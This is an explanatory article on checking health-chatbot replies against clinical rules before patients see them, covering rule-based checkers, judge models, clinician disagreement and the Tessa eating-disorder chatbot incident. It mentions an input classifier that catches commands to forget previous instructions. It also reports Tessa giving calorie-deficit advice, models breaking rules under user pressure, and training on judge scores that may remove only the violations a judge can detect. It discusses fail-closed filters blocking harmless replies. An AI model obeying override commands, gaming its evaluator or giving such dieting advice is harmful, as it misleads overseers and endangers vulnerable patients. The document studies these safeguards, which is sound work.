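# Checking AI replies against clinical rules before patients see them: how it works and whether it reduces violations

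## What a post-generation check is and what it is meant to achieve

A post-generation check is a test that software applies to a chatbot's reply after a language model has drafted it and before the user sees it. Developers of health chatbots use these checks to enforce clinical rules, which state what a reply must or must not contain and come from clinical practice or a treatment protocol. For example, a rule might require every reply to a suicidal patient to include a crisis line, or forbid the chatbot to name a drug dose. If a draft breaks a rule, the software blocks it, adds text to it, edits it or has the model write a new one.

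Older health chatbots had little need for post-generation checks because their designers wrote every reply in advance, and a clinician could read the whole script before any patient did. A large language model composes each reply as it goes, using statistical patterns in its training text, so nobody can review its replies ahead of time. Even so, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots and found that only a minority surrounded the model with filters, risk classifiers or scripted logic.

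### One turn, from message to review

Woebot, a self-help chatbot for mood and anxiety, is a well-documented example of a system with safeguards at every stage. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the generative version, which 81 adults used for two weeks in 2023.

When a user typed a message, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first screened it for signs that the user meant to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the message did not reach the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines instead. Another classifier caught off-topic input, such as gibberish or a command to forget previous instructions. Messages that passed went to the model with a short list of written rules, including "do not diagnose" and "do not provide medical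 advice". The model then drafted a reply. Before the user saw it, software checked its format and searched it for banned words, and a content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, looked for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language.

Other systems handle failed drafts in other ways. The checker in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) either adds a line recommending professional help or replaces the whole reply with a stock message, depending on the rule. In *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), another language model edited the rejected draft.

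The last stage is human review. After the Woebot trial, pairs of staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the predefined rules, but they disliked four. In one of these, a user had said only that they felt hungover, and the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

A post-generation check inspects what the model has written, unlike several safeguards that are easily confused with it. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation, makes some replies more likely and others less. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, does the same by changing the model itself. Olisaeloka and colleagues counted fine-tuning in 12 of their 21 studies and prompting in nine. An input classifier inspects only the patient's text, so it can miss a harmful answer to a harmless question.

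After-the-fact evaluation covers the text that needs checking, but too late to change it. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), for instance, a language model rates a completed session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), identifies the three weakest areas of competence and suggests what the therapist should do differently next time. A post-generation check has to judge a single reply while the patient waits. The checker that Lyu and colleagues built took about 14 seconds per exchange.

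### Two drafts

Two invented cases show how much the difficulty of checking can vary.

A patient who stopped taking sertraline, a common antidepressant, asks a chatbot about starting again. The chatbot drafts a reply that says, "You can restart sertraline at 100 mg a day." According to the NHS's *What sertraline is for*, the right dose depends on the condition being treated, and a doctor may start with a low dose and raise it after a week or more to limit side effects. Some other medicines, including warfarin and ibuprofen, may not mix well with sertraline. The chatbot doesn't know what the patient is being treated for or what else they take, so 100 mg could be the wrong dose for them.

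The other patient is in exposure therapy for social anxiety, a treatment in which people face the situations they fear in a safe and planned way. This week's exercise is to attend a colleague's party, which the patient is dreading and wants to skip. The draft reply reads: "That sounds exhausting. It's completely fine to stay home tonight and look after yourself." That would be a decent answer in most conversations, but here it endorses the avoidance that the therapy is meant to reduce. The American Psychological Association's *What is Exposure Therapy?* and Harvard Health's *Exposure therapy* both explain that avoiding a feared situation may ease the fear in the short term but make it worse over the long term.

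A program could find the violation in the sertraline draft from the draft alone, because the dose is in the text. Nothing in the party draft's wording is wrong, so a checker could flag it only if it was also told that the patient is in exposure therapy and that the party is the exercise.

### Kinds of clinical rule

The easiest rules to check concern required or forbidden content. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, settle on four rules for mental health chatbots. Under one rule, a reply may name or explain a medicine but must never give a dose or instructions for taking it. Another requires certain replies to contain 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. An exact text search can show whether a reply contains either number.

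Rules about scope are harder to check, because a chatbot can overstep its role in many different wordings, from a plain diagnosis ("You have ADHD") to something close to one ("What you describe fits ADHD very closely"). *When conviction outpaces evidence* reports a test of three language models on synthetic conversations with adults who suspected they had ADHD. The models crossed into diagnosis in 22.2% of replies when the simulated user grew more convinced without offering new clinical evidence, compared with 9.6% when the evidence itself grew. A user's insistence alone seems to be enough to make a model break a "do not diagnose" rule.

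Other rules depend on the patient's state. In the rule set that Lyu and colleagues tested, a reply has to recommend a professional only if the patient's condition is at least moderately severe, and has to include a crisis number only in a crisis or where self-harm is involved. The same reply can be correct for one patient and a violation for another, so the checker has to assess the patient as well as the text. People find severity difficult to assess too, and the two clinicians chose the same level for 59 of 94 messages, although they were rarely more than one level apart. The rules also count a question about medication quantities as a sign of crisis, so on a strict reading, the reply to the patient asking about sertraline might have to include a crisis number as well as leave out the dose.

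Rules about fidelity are the hardest. *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity* (Devilee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity as the degree to which an intervention runs as its developers intended, including its phases, their order and the criteria for moving on. Its example is Competitive Memory Training, a seven-phase treatment for negative self-evaluation. In the first phase, the chatbot should draw out the patient's negative beliefs without reframing them. In the second, it should prompt positive memories. Inviting the patient to recall a proud moment is therefore appropriate in the second phase but premature in the first.

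Fidelity violations can also look like good care. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the example of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. A model that skips the stage of reliving the trauma in imagination would still score well on empathy and fluency while undermining the treatment. A transcript in *TherapyGym* (2026) is similar to the party draft. The chatbot tells a patient, "You don't have to talk to Ivan right now." In the annotations, this counts as emotional reassurance, but the expected CBT steps are marked absent. A checker that sees one draft at a time has no obvious way to detect such an omission.

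### Missed violations and false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a checker works. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it does not flag. A false alarm is an acceptable reply that it flags.

Sensitivity and specificity are informative only together, because a checker can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everything or perfect specificity by flagging nothing. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared a judge model, a language model prompted to rate another model's output, with human raters on research proposals that had to obey fixed constraints. When only its low scores counted as flags, the judge cleared 77 of the 79 proposals in which the humans saw no violation, a specificity of 97.5%. But it flagged only 5 of the 30 in which they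 did see one, so relying on its verdicts alone would have greatly understated the number of proposals with violations.

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common violations are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts break a rule and that a checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will catch 45 violations and miss five. It will also flag 95 of the 950 acceptable drafts, so about two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. These can cause problems. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* describes a filter that replaced every suspect answer with advice to contact a provider. The paper concludes that the filter would probably be counterproductive in real use, because patients would call about things their preparation instructions already covered.

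A checker's sensitivity also varies by rule. A search for drug names followed by a dose in milligrams might catch nearly every draft like the sertraline one but none like the one about the party.

### Why instructions alone do not hold

A simpler alternative to a post-generation check is to write the clinical rules into the system prompt and trust the model to follow them. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that chatbots relying mainly on prompts had the most visible failures, including missed suicidal content. Devilee and colleagues note that prompt instructions influence what a model writes but don't guarantee that it will comply.

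Long conversations make this worse. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models followed instructions about the form or style of their answers in simulated conversations of 50 turns. With one instruction at the start, compliance fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. With three instructions introduced one at a time, it fell by 63%. For the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compliance fell by at most 12% with a single instruction but by 40% when instructions accumulated. None of these instructions were clinical rules, but there is no obvious reason to expect compliance with clinical rules to hold up better.

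Models can break rules that they can still recite. Kruthof put seven models through six-turn conversations in which the user kept pressing for changes ("Make it more novel"), and asked them along the way to restate their constraints. They did so almost perfectly, but their proposals went on to break those same constraints. The share of conversations with this pattern ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and a stricter judge found a higher share for every model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common explanation for broken rules, that the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows, but this can't fully explain Kruthof's results. Reminding a model of a rule may therefore not help much, whereas testing the finished draft doesn't depend on the model's obedience.

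These results predate the current generation of models, and developers are making the models themselves safer. OpenAI reports in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that new training and safety notes improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Safer models weaken the case for a checker. If violations in the example above fell from 50 to five per 1,000 drafts, the same checker would catch four or five of them and still raise about 100 false alarms.

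### The Tessa incident

The example most often cited for checking replies just before they are sent is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and wrote all of its responses in advance because they judged that AI was not ready for these patients. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the chief executive of Cass, the company that operated Tessa, said a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI.

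In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to tell her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the shutdown came less than a week after news that Tessa would replace the staff of NEDA's helpline. NEDA said nobody had told it about the upgrade, while Cass said its contract covered the change.

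Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, argue that explicit checks at the final step would have prevented the advice, and in a small evaluation their own filter intercepted similar dieting content. This is plausible for Maxwell's exchange, because Tessa's advice was full of numeric targets, which one of the rules in Lyu and colleagues' set forbids in conversations about disordered eating. But in an earlier complaint, from October 2022, another eating disorder specialist reported that Tessa had urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. A simple filter would probably have let that advice through, because it contains no number or alarming word. Cass and the researchers still disagree about who wrote it. Reddy and Reddy also call for control over configuration changes and for routes to human help alongside any filter.

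### The argument for filtering

The case for post-generation checks rests on four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The rules capture what matters.** Clinicians who did not write the rules should agree with them, and most of the harmful replies found in real conversations should turn out to break one. Woebot's remark about hangovers broke none.
2. **The checker finds violations.** This calls for sensitivity and specificity, rule by rule, measured against replies that clinicians have labelled.
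3. **The correction repairs them.** Raters need to compare the draft with its replacement and ask whether the patient still gets a useful answer. Deleting the dose from the sertraline draft is easy, but the patient also needs to know whom to ask.
4. **Fewer violations mean less harm.** Only patients can supply this evidence, ideally in a trial where everyone uses the same chatbot and half of them have the filter switched on.

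The success rates of the steps in this chain multiply. If 70% of harmful replies break a rule, the checker flags 80% of those, and the correction step fixes 90% of the flagged replies, the filter fixes only about half of all harmful replies (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504), even though each rate is at least 70%.

The link from violations to harm is the hardest to establish, because harm may not come from any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbots and mental health, argues that users can deteriorate over days or weeks through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, without receiving any overtly unsafe text. A checker that screens each draft for forbidden content could pass every reply in such a conversation.

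## Turning clinical judgement into rules a machine can apply

Software can enforce a clinical rule only after someone has written it precisely enough to apply without interpretation, and clinical guidance is rarely that precise. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes an attempt to code the reasons for withholding clot-dissolving treatment from stroke patients. The team left out five rules because the rules contained words such as "major" and "unclear" or had no time limits. One contained the phrase "recent severe haemorrhage" without a definition of "recent".

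Engineering requirements can be ambiguous too. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic several times. For 12 of them, the translations differed in meaning. For example, when a requirement gave a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, some translations allowed the end points and others did not. Rewording the 12 requirements removed the differences.

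Words like "crisis" and "distress" are much vaguer than a temperature range. Lyu and colleagues tried to define them precisely for mental health chatbots. Their work is a useful test of the first step in the argument for filtering, that the rules capture what matters.

### The four checks

The research team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and the two clinicians corrected and finalised them. The clinicians separately reviewed 94 messages from chatbot users and marked how severe each one was and which checks it required. They also answered design questions, such as which crisis lines should count.

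| Check | A reply fails if | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | replaces the reply with a stock message |
| Referral | severity is at least moderate, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | adds a referral line |
| Medication boundary | the reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | replaces the reply with a stock message |
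| Non-reinforcement | the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | replaces the reply with a stock message |

The full rules settle many finer points. "I can't take it anymore" signals a crisis if the user is talking about their life, but not if they are talking about a breakup. A reply that only tells the user to "call a crisis line" fails the first check because it contains neither number. A reply warning that "1,200 calories is too low" counts as giving a numeric target, even though it argues against that target. Both clinicians preferred this cautious reading, which they can still revise.

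Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the four checks fully define safe support, and the draft reply about the party in the previous section shows one gap. The non-reinforcement check covers only self-harm and disordered eating, so no rule stops a chatbot from encouraging a socially anxious patient to stay at home.

### From a message to a verdict

The checker first collects facts about the exchange by asking Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, sixteen questions in a single call. Seven are about the user's message, such as whether it mentions lethal means and how much distress it shows. The other nine are about the reply, such as whether it names a medicine and whether it gives a dose. One of these nine questions is whether the reply contains 988 or 911, and an exact text search overrides the model's answer to it.

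Ordinary code then sets severity to "crisis" if the message contains any of four signals: an indication that the user may harm themselves or someone else, acute distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantities. Otherwise, it sets severity to the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how much the user's symptoms impair their functioning. The code does not add the grades together, so a user with moderate distress and moderate impairment counts as moderate.

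The code then runs the four checks. If a reply fails more than one, the crisis-resource check takes precedence over everything else, and replacing the reply takes precedence over adding a line. The same facts always produce the same verdict, and the checker records which facts and rules led to it.

The draft reply "You can restart sertraline at 100 mg a day" names a medicine and gives a dose, so it fails the medication check and a stock message replaces it. The message depends on what the patient asked. If they asked how much to take, that question may count as a sign of crisis. The crisis-resource check then takes precedence, so a patient with a routine question about an antidepressant would receive a message meant for people in crisis.

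Small changes to the draft show how literal the rules are. "Talk to your doctor before restarting sertraline" correctly passes the medication and referral checks. But "You can restart at 100 mg a day" also passes the medication check, because under the rule a dose counts only if the reply names a medicine. The referral check might add a line about seeing a professional, but the patient would still see the dose unless something else in the exchange triggered a block.

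### What the solver proves

Lyu and colleagues tested their rules with the solver Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To prove that a rule set has some property, a researcher uses the solver to search for a combination of facts that would violate that property. If none exists, the property always holds.

They proved seven properties, five about severity (for example, that it never falls below either of the two grades) and two about the crisis-resource check. They also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one verdict. The filter in *Preventing Another Tessa*, which combines word searches with a language model, has no comparable proof. When a clinician changes a rule, the team can use the solver to repeat the proofs within seconds and see whether the change has broken anything. The solver does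 not run during conversations.

*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies, reports that using formal checks of this kind on clinical guidelines exposed contradictory recommendations and dead ends that human reviewers often missed. In one of the studies, guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretically possible patient profiles. However, the review found almost no evidence about how such methods affect clinical safety.

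A proof covers only the rules as written and the facts as supplied. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to test whether the diagnosis in a radiology report follows from the findings. A diagnosis that follows from incorrect findings can still be wrong. Hall and Eiers warn of a similar problem with rules, since verification "can succeed while checking the wrong specification entirely". All seven proofs hold despite the loophole for unnamed medicines, because the code follows the rule exactly as written.

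### How far clinicians agree

Whether the rules are right is a question for clinicians, and even the two who finalised them often disagreed about when they apply. Lyu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The clinicians agreed on whether the crisis-resource check was relevant for 80 of the 94 messages (85%). But because most messages did not need a crisis resource, the clinicians would have agreed on about 64% by chance, so kappa was only 0.589. Kappa was 0.501 for the referral check, 0.723 for non-reinforcement and 0.883 for medication, although the medication check applied to only five messages. Agreement was weakest on the referral and crisis-resource checks, which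 both depend on how unwell the user is.

Some disagreements came from gaps in the rules, which the clinicians could close. One message about self-injury raised the question of whether "harm to self" includes injury without suicidal intent. One of the clinicians decided in writing that it does, but that disordered eating does not count. The team added a trigger based on this decision, so any conversation about self-harm now requires a crisis number, whatever its severity. They also used the solver to prove that a conversation about disordered eating below crisis level never triggers the crisis-resource check.

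Other disagreements were settled by seniority.

For 52 of the 94 messages, the reference label is the one the more experienced clinician chose, and no third clinician gave an opinion. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a different or larger panel might have written different rules.

Clinicians may disagree about the judgements that the rules are meant to capture. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Depending on the scale, differences between the replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than on most other topics. In interviews, they gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings. One gave high marks for professional boundaries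 only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, while another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist rated four out of five for boundaries, the first rated 163 as two.

A written rule could settle that dispute by stating whether a reminder is compulsory, and clinicians seem to agree more when the question is narrow. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists graded the suicide risk in 20 online posts on the same four-level scale. Their kappas ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, on a version of the measure that penalises near misses only lightly, and they never differed by more than one level. But they were grading the risk to each post's writer, which is a different task from deciding how a chatbot should reply.

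Studies of replies show more serious disagreements. Six clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached a respectable overall reliability of 0.77, but in 27.5% of their 229 disagreements, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as having high potential for harm. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in conversations with adolescents, reports agreement of 0.55 among three clinicians, using a different statistic that is not directly comparable. These clinicians disagreed mainly over when a criterion applied. For instance, they found it hard to weigh asking about risk early against raising worries that the young person had not mentioned. A rule about such a case would have to side with some clinicians against others.

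### A judge model with the same rules

A simpler design would skip the sixteen facts, give a language model the rules and ask it whether a reply breaks them. Lyu and colleagues compared this approach with their own on 294 single exchanges from *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental health crises. For the simpler design, they used the same Llama model and the same rule text.

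The two methods reached the same final outcome in 104 of the 294 exchanges (35.4%). Random variation can't explain this, because the judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs. They agreed 95.2% of the time on the medication check, but only 48.6% on crisis resources and 42.2% on referrals.

The largest group of disagreements came from the judge flagging replies for lacking a crisis resource when they already contained one. It did this for 55 of the 65 replies that included 988 or 911. When the same model was given the sixteen questions, one of which covered whether a reply contained a recognised resource, it marked 54 of those 55 as containing one. It could evidently find the number but failed to apply the rule. When prompted to explain its reasoning, the judge still flagged 54. The comparison with the rule-based checker isn't perfectly matched, because the judge did not receive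 the result of the text search, whereas the rule-based checker can't make this error.

The judge also flagged 106 replies for reinforcing harmful behaviour. The paper's first author reviewed 20 of them and found that 19 neither gave a numeric target nor affirmed the behaviour. Here explanations cut the number of flags from 106 to 35, so at least some of the judge's errors depend on how it is prompted.

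The judge, however, raised fewer false crisis alarms. The clinicians labelled 13 of 94 replies as missing a crisis number they should have had, and the other 81 as acceptable on this point. Each method caught 11 of the 13 violations, but the rule-based checker wrongly flagged 39 of the 81 acceptable replies (52% specificity), compared with 23 for the judge (72%). As a result, 11 of the checker's 50 flags were correct, compared with 11 of the judge's 34. In a separate sample of 50 exchanges chosen as benign, the checker blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four.

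With only 13 violations, the test can't show which method misses fewer. It does suggest that breaking the decision into facts fixed the part a text search could handle, but not the harder problem of recognising a crisis. Lyu and colleagues tested only Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, in both roles, so a current model might do better at both.

### The cost of treating uncertainty as danger

When the model can't determine a fact from a single exchange, the checker applies a fail-closed policy, which treats anything unknown as the dangerous case. The checker counts an unclear crisis signal as present, unclear distress as high, and a conversation with unclear context as being about self-harm.

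Fail-closed design is common in computer security. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, blocks a request whenever its classifier times out or returns an unreadable answer. It does so because a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". False alarms can do more damage in mental health. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that a safe reply can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

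Lyu and colleagues tested whether their policy blocked too many replies, using 500 borderline prompts from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of health questions that sound risky but that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. They ran the checker on the same replies before and after a revision, which added the self-injury trigger, narrowed the definition of acute distress and reworded the questions to the model. On the clinicians' 94 messages, the specificity of the crisis signal rose from 27.6% to 60.5% after the revision, but its sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. On the 500 borderline prompts, the share of replies that the checker blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

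Because the checker stores its facts, the researchers could find out why the number of blocked replies rose from 30 to 80 after the revision. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. With the old rules and the new facts, the checker blocked 74 replies. The reworded questions therefore account for 44 of the 50 extra blocks and the rule changes for six. In 56 exchanges, the model left acute distress undetermined under the narrower definition. Each of these counted as a crisis under the fail-closed policy, and the checker blocked all 56 replies.

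Besides blocking some replies, the checker added a referral line to 364 others, in 359 cases because it treated unknown distress or impairment as high. The prompt didn't specify whether the model should answer "none" or "undetermined" when a message gave no evidence of distress, which may explain some of these referrals. Only 56 of the 500 replies (11.2%) went through unchanged.

Other policies would have produced very different results from the same facts. If unknown facts had counted as harmless, the checker would have passed 471 replies and blocked 24. Sending every exchange with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have diverted 431 of the 500. We can't tell from these figures which policy is safest, because the prompts were chosen to be harmless and so show the drawbacks of caution but not its benefits. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether their policy catches crises that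 the others would miss. They chose the policy themselves, and the two clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing its drawbacks.

Counting unknown facts as harmless would not fix the checker's false alarms either. Doing so changed only two outcomes on the 294 exchanges used to compare the checker with the judge. Most of the false crisis alarms there must have come from facts the model marked as known, or from the rules themselves.

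Another option is to keep "unknown" as a separate answer for longer. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches patients to guidelines before a model writes its reply. It labels each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown, and asks a language model about an unknown only if the answer could change which guidelines apply. In the paper's example, a man has chest tightness and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. A normal heart test does not rule out a blood clot, so the system keeps the guideline on clots under consideration. The system doesn't check the finished reply, but a post-generation check could use the same idea and ask the patient a question in cases where the fail-closed policy would block the reply.

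### When the facts are wrong

The most serious objection to this kind of checker is that it can reach a wrong verdict even when its logic is valid. The rules may be clinically wrong, or the model may supply false facts, and the solver would detect neither problem. The fail-closed policy doesn't protect against false facts either, because it applies only when the model reports a fact as unknown.

The facts the model supplies may be unreliable. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) used the same Llama model to answer a different set of questions about 200 prompts and compared its answers with those of six human raters. For eight prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm, the kind of message where a mental health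 checker matters most. The model also wrongly labelled 43 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions, though it missed none that did.

A wrong fact can also change how much effect a rule has. The new self-injury trigger changed the outcome of five of the 294 exchanges when the facts came from the old questions, and 42 when they came from the reworded questions. A clinician who approved the trigger based on the first figure would have greatly underestimated its effect.

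Lyu and colleagues concede that their proofs don't show whether the facts are true, but they argue that errors in their checker can be traced and repaired. If a fact is wrong, developers can fix the question that produced it. If the facts are right but the verdict is wrong, the rule goes back to the clinicians. The analysis of the 50 extra blocks shows that this can work, as does a test in which they made the model's answers more random. The checker's verdict changed in 37 of 294 exchanges, and they could trace every change to a particular fact. The judge's verdict changed in 30, but there was no record of why.

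Someone must notice an error before it can be traced. The record behind a wrongly blocked reply looks as orderly as the record behind a correct one, and nobody has tested whether these records help an independent auditor find mistakes. The clinicians labelled only the users' messages, so apart from the search for 988 and 911, the facts about replies, including whether a reply gives a dose, have never been checked against a human standard. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their checker is not ready for users, citing the 56 of 500 replies that passed unchanged.

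## Using a second language model as the checker

The most common design is the simpler alternative from the previous section, in which a judge model reads the rules, the conversation and the draft and gives a verdict. The judge can be given rules that nobody has managed to write as code, such as "do not encourage avoidance", but whether it finds a violation seems to depend heavily on the kind of violation.

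### Writing the prompt

The judge prompt in *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is fairly typical. It named one fault, such as speculating about a user's symptoms, showed a reply with that fault and experts' comments on it, and then presented a new question and reply. The judge had to answer "yes", "no" or "I am not sure" in a fixed format and give a brief reason. A filter needs the fixed format because software has to act on the verdict. The reason helps if a person or another model has to repair the draft.

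Prompt changes that seem helpful can make a judge less accurate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested several on excerpts from published and simulated courses of CBT. In the harder of their two tasks, the judge had to prefer the counsellor's original reply to four subtly flawed ones. GPT-4o mini did so 62.7% of the time. Adding two worked examples lowered its score to 60.0%, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 57.8%. Adding relevant CBT reference material raised it to 65.8%. For all three models tested, the reference material raised scores and the worked examples lowered them. Asking the smallest model to review and refine its own answer cut its score from 40.0% to 20.7%.

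Examples can also improve a judge's ratings. In *TherapyGym*, short illustrations of each therapy skill raised the correlation between Claude 3.7's ratings and clinicians' ratings from 0.51 to 0.56, but whole sample dialogues with ratings made the judge substantially worse. Developers therefore have to test each version of a prompt against replies that clinicians have labelled.

### One judge or several

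Developers can also split the rules among several judges, as Waaler and colleagues did with the three judges in their critical analysis filter. A narrow judge needs a shorter prompt, and developers can measure and correct it without changing the others. They can also give it information that only its rule requires. For example, a judge that checks whether replies encourage avoidance needs the patient's treatment plan, which a judge that checks for drug doses can do without.

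False alarms accumulate when any one judge can stop a draft. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable drafts, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will pass only about 86% of acceptable drafts (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the filter will wrongly flag about 14%. Requiring two judges to agree would reduce this, but it makes no sense if each judge enforces a different rule.

A judge can be inaccurate even when it is asked a narrow question. Li and colleagues had eight judges look for one fault at a time in 1,080 replies to questions that clinicians had written to provoke those faults. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.50. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The highest accuracy was 74%, about what a judge that never flagged anything would have scored, because only about a quarter of the replies had the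 fault in question.

### Shared blind spots

The judge may be the same model that wrote the draft, or a closely related model with similar training. If training has taught a model that telling a distressed person "you are safe" is always good, it may both write that sentence and approve it. Adding a second judge helps only if it catches violations the first one misses. If each judge misses 15% of violations and their misses are unrelated, about 2% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 15% still get through.

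The evidence for shared blind spots is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues found that models within the Llama, Gemini and Claude families made similar mistakes. For instance, on questions designed to elicit advice about specific therapy techniques, two Llama models gave it in 55% and 65% of replies, compared with 20% and 26% for two Gemini models. But the rate rose from 20% for GPT-4 to 85% for GPT-5, so models that share a brand name can still behave differently. These figures also come from replies the models wrote, and a model acting as a checker might recognise a mistake that it would make itself.

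*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested whether judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI favoured models from their own company. On average they did not, and two of the three graded those models more strictly. This doesn't rule out shared errors, because a judge can grade a related model strictly overall and still miss the mistakes that both tend to make.

Training a chatbot on a judge's scores can create a similar problem. *TherapyGym* used these scores as the reward in training. Before training, the judge and the clinicians both found safety violations at an average rate of 0.38 across four categories. Afterwards, the judge put the rate at 0.13 and the clinicians at 0.20. The test was small, so the gap could be due to chance, but training that mainly removed the violations the judge could detect would also produce such a gap. A filter that rewrites a draft repeatedly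 until the judge approves it could have the same effect.

### A hand check of one judge's criticisms

Few researchers have checked which of a judge model's individual criticisms were right. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that no patient talks to. The system generates artificial conversations among ambulance crews, patients and bystanders from real patient records. Rule-based programs check the facts and the order of topics in each draft, and a judge model checks its style against a rubric by an emergency medical services expert. The rubric concerns how crews talk, so breaking it would not endanger anyone. But the judge, like one in a health chatbot, compares a draft with written rules and reports violations.

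The researchers read the judge's criticisms of 43 dialogues and found that 77.02% of the criticisms accurately identified a violation.

| Error | Share of wrong criticisms | Share of all criticisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 56.9% | 13.1% | The judge objected to a crew member reporting vital signs, which the rubric allows |
| Wrong rule | 27.3% | 6.3% | The judge objected to a leading question about a peanut allergy but cited a rule about vital signs |
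| Invented rule | 15.8% | 3.6% | The judge required the dispatcher to give exact scene details in the first turn |

Citing the wrong rule does little harm if the filter only blocks the draft, because the draft did contain a violation. Counting these cases, about 83% of the criticisms pointed to a real problem. The error matters more if a model edits the draft to follow the criticism, because the model would change how the crew reports vital signs and leave the leading question in place.

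Invented rules should be the easiest errors to prevent. A developer could require the judge to cite the rule's number and quote the offending words, then use ordinary code to reject any criticism whose rule is not on the list or whose quotation is not in the draft. This would not help with the largest group of errors, in which the judge misapplies a real rule. The Llama judge that Lyu and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when it flagged replies for lacking a crisis number they contained.

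The 77% figure does not measure sensitivity, because Ge and colleagues had no list of the violations that the judge should have found. The figure would probably be lower for a chatbot whose drafts rarely break a rule, for reasons given in the last part of this section.

### What judges miss

Missed violations are the more serious concern for patients, and Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on them. They took 100 questions from a public counselling forum and collected four answers to each, three from language models and one from a human therapist. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers, with five rating each one, and copied out any sentences they considered unauthorised medical advice, factually wrong or toxic. Toxic sentences included stigmatising and dismissive language as well as abuse. Nine language models then did the same task.

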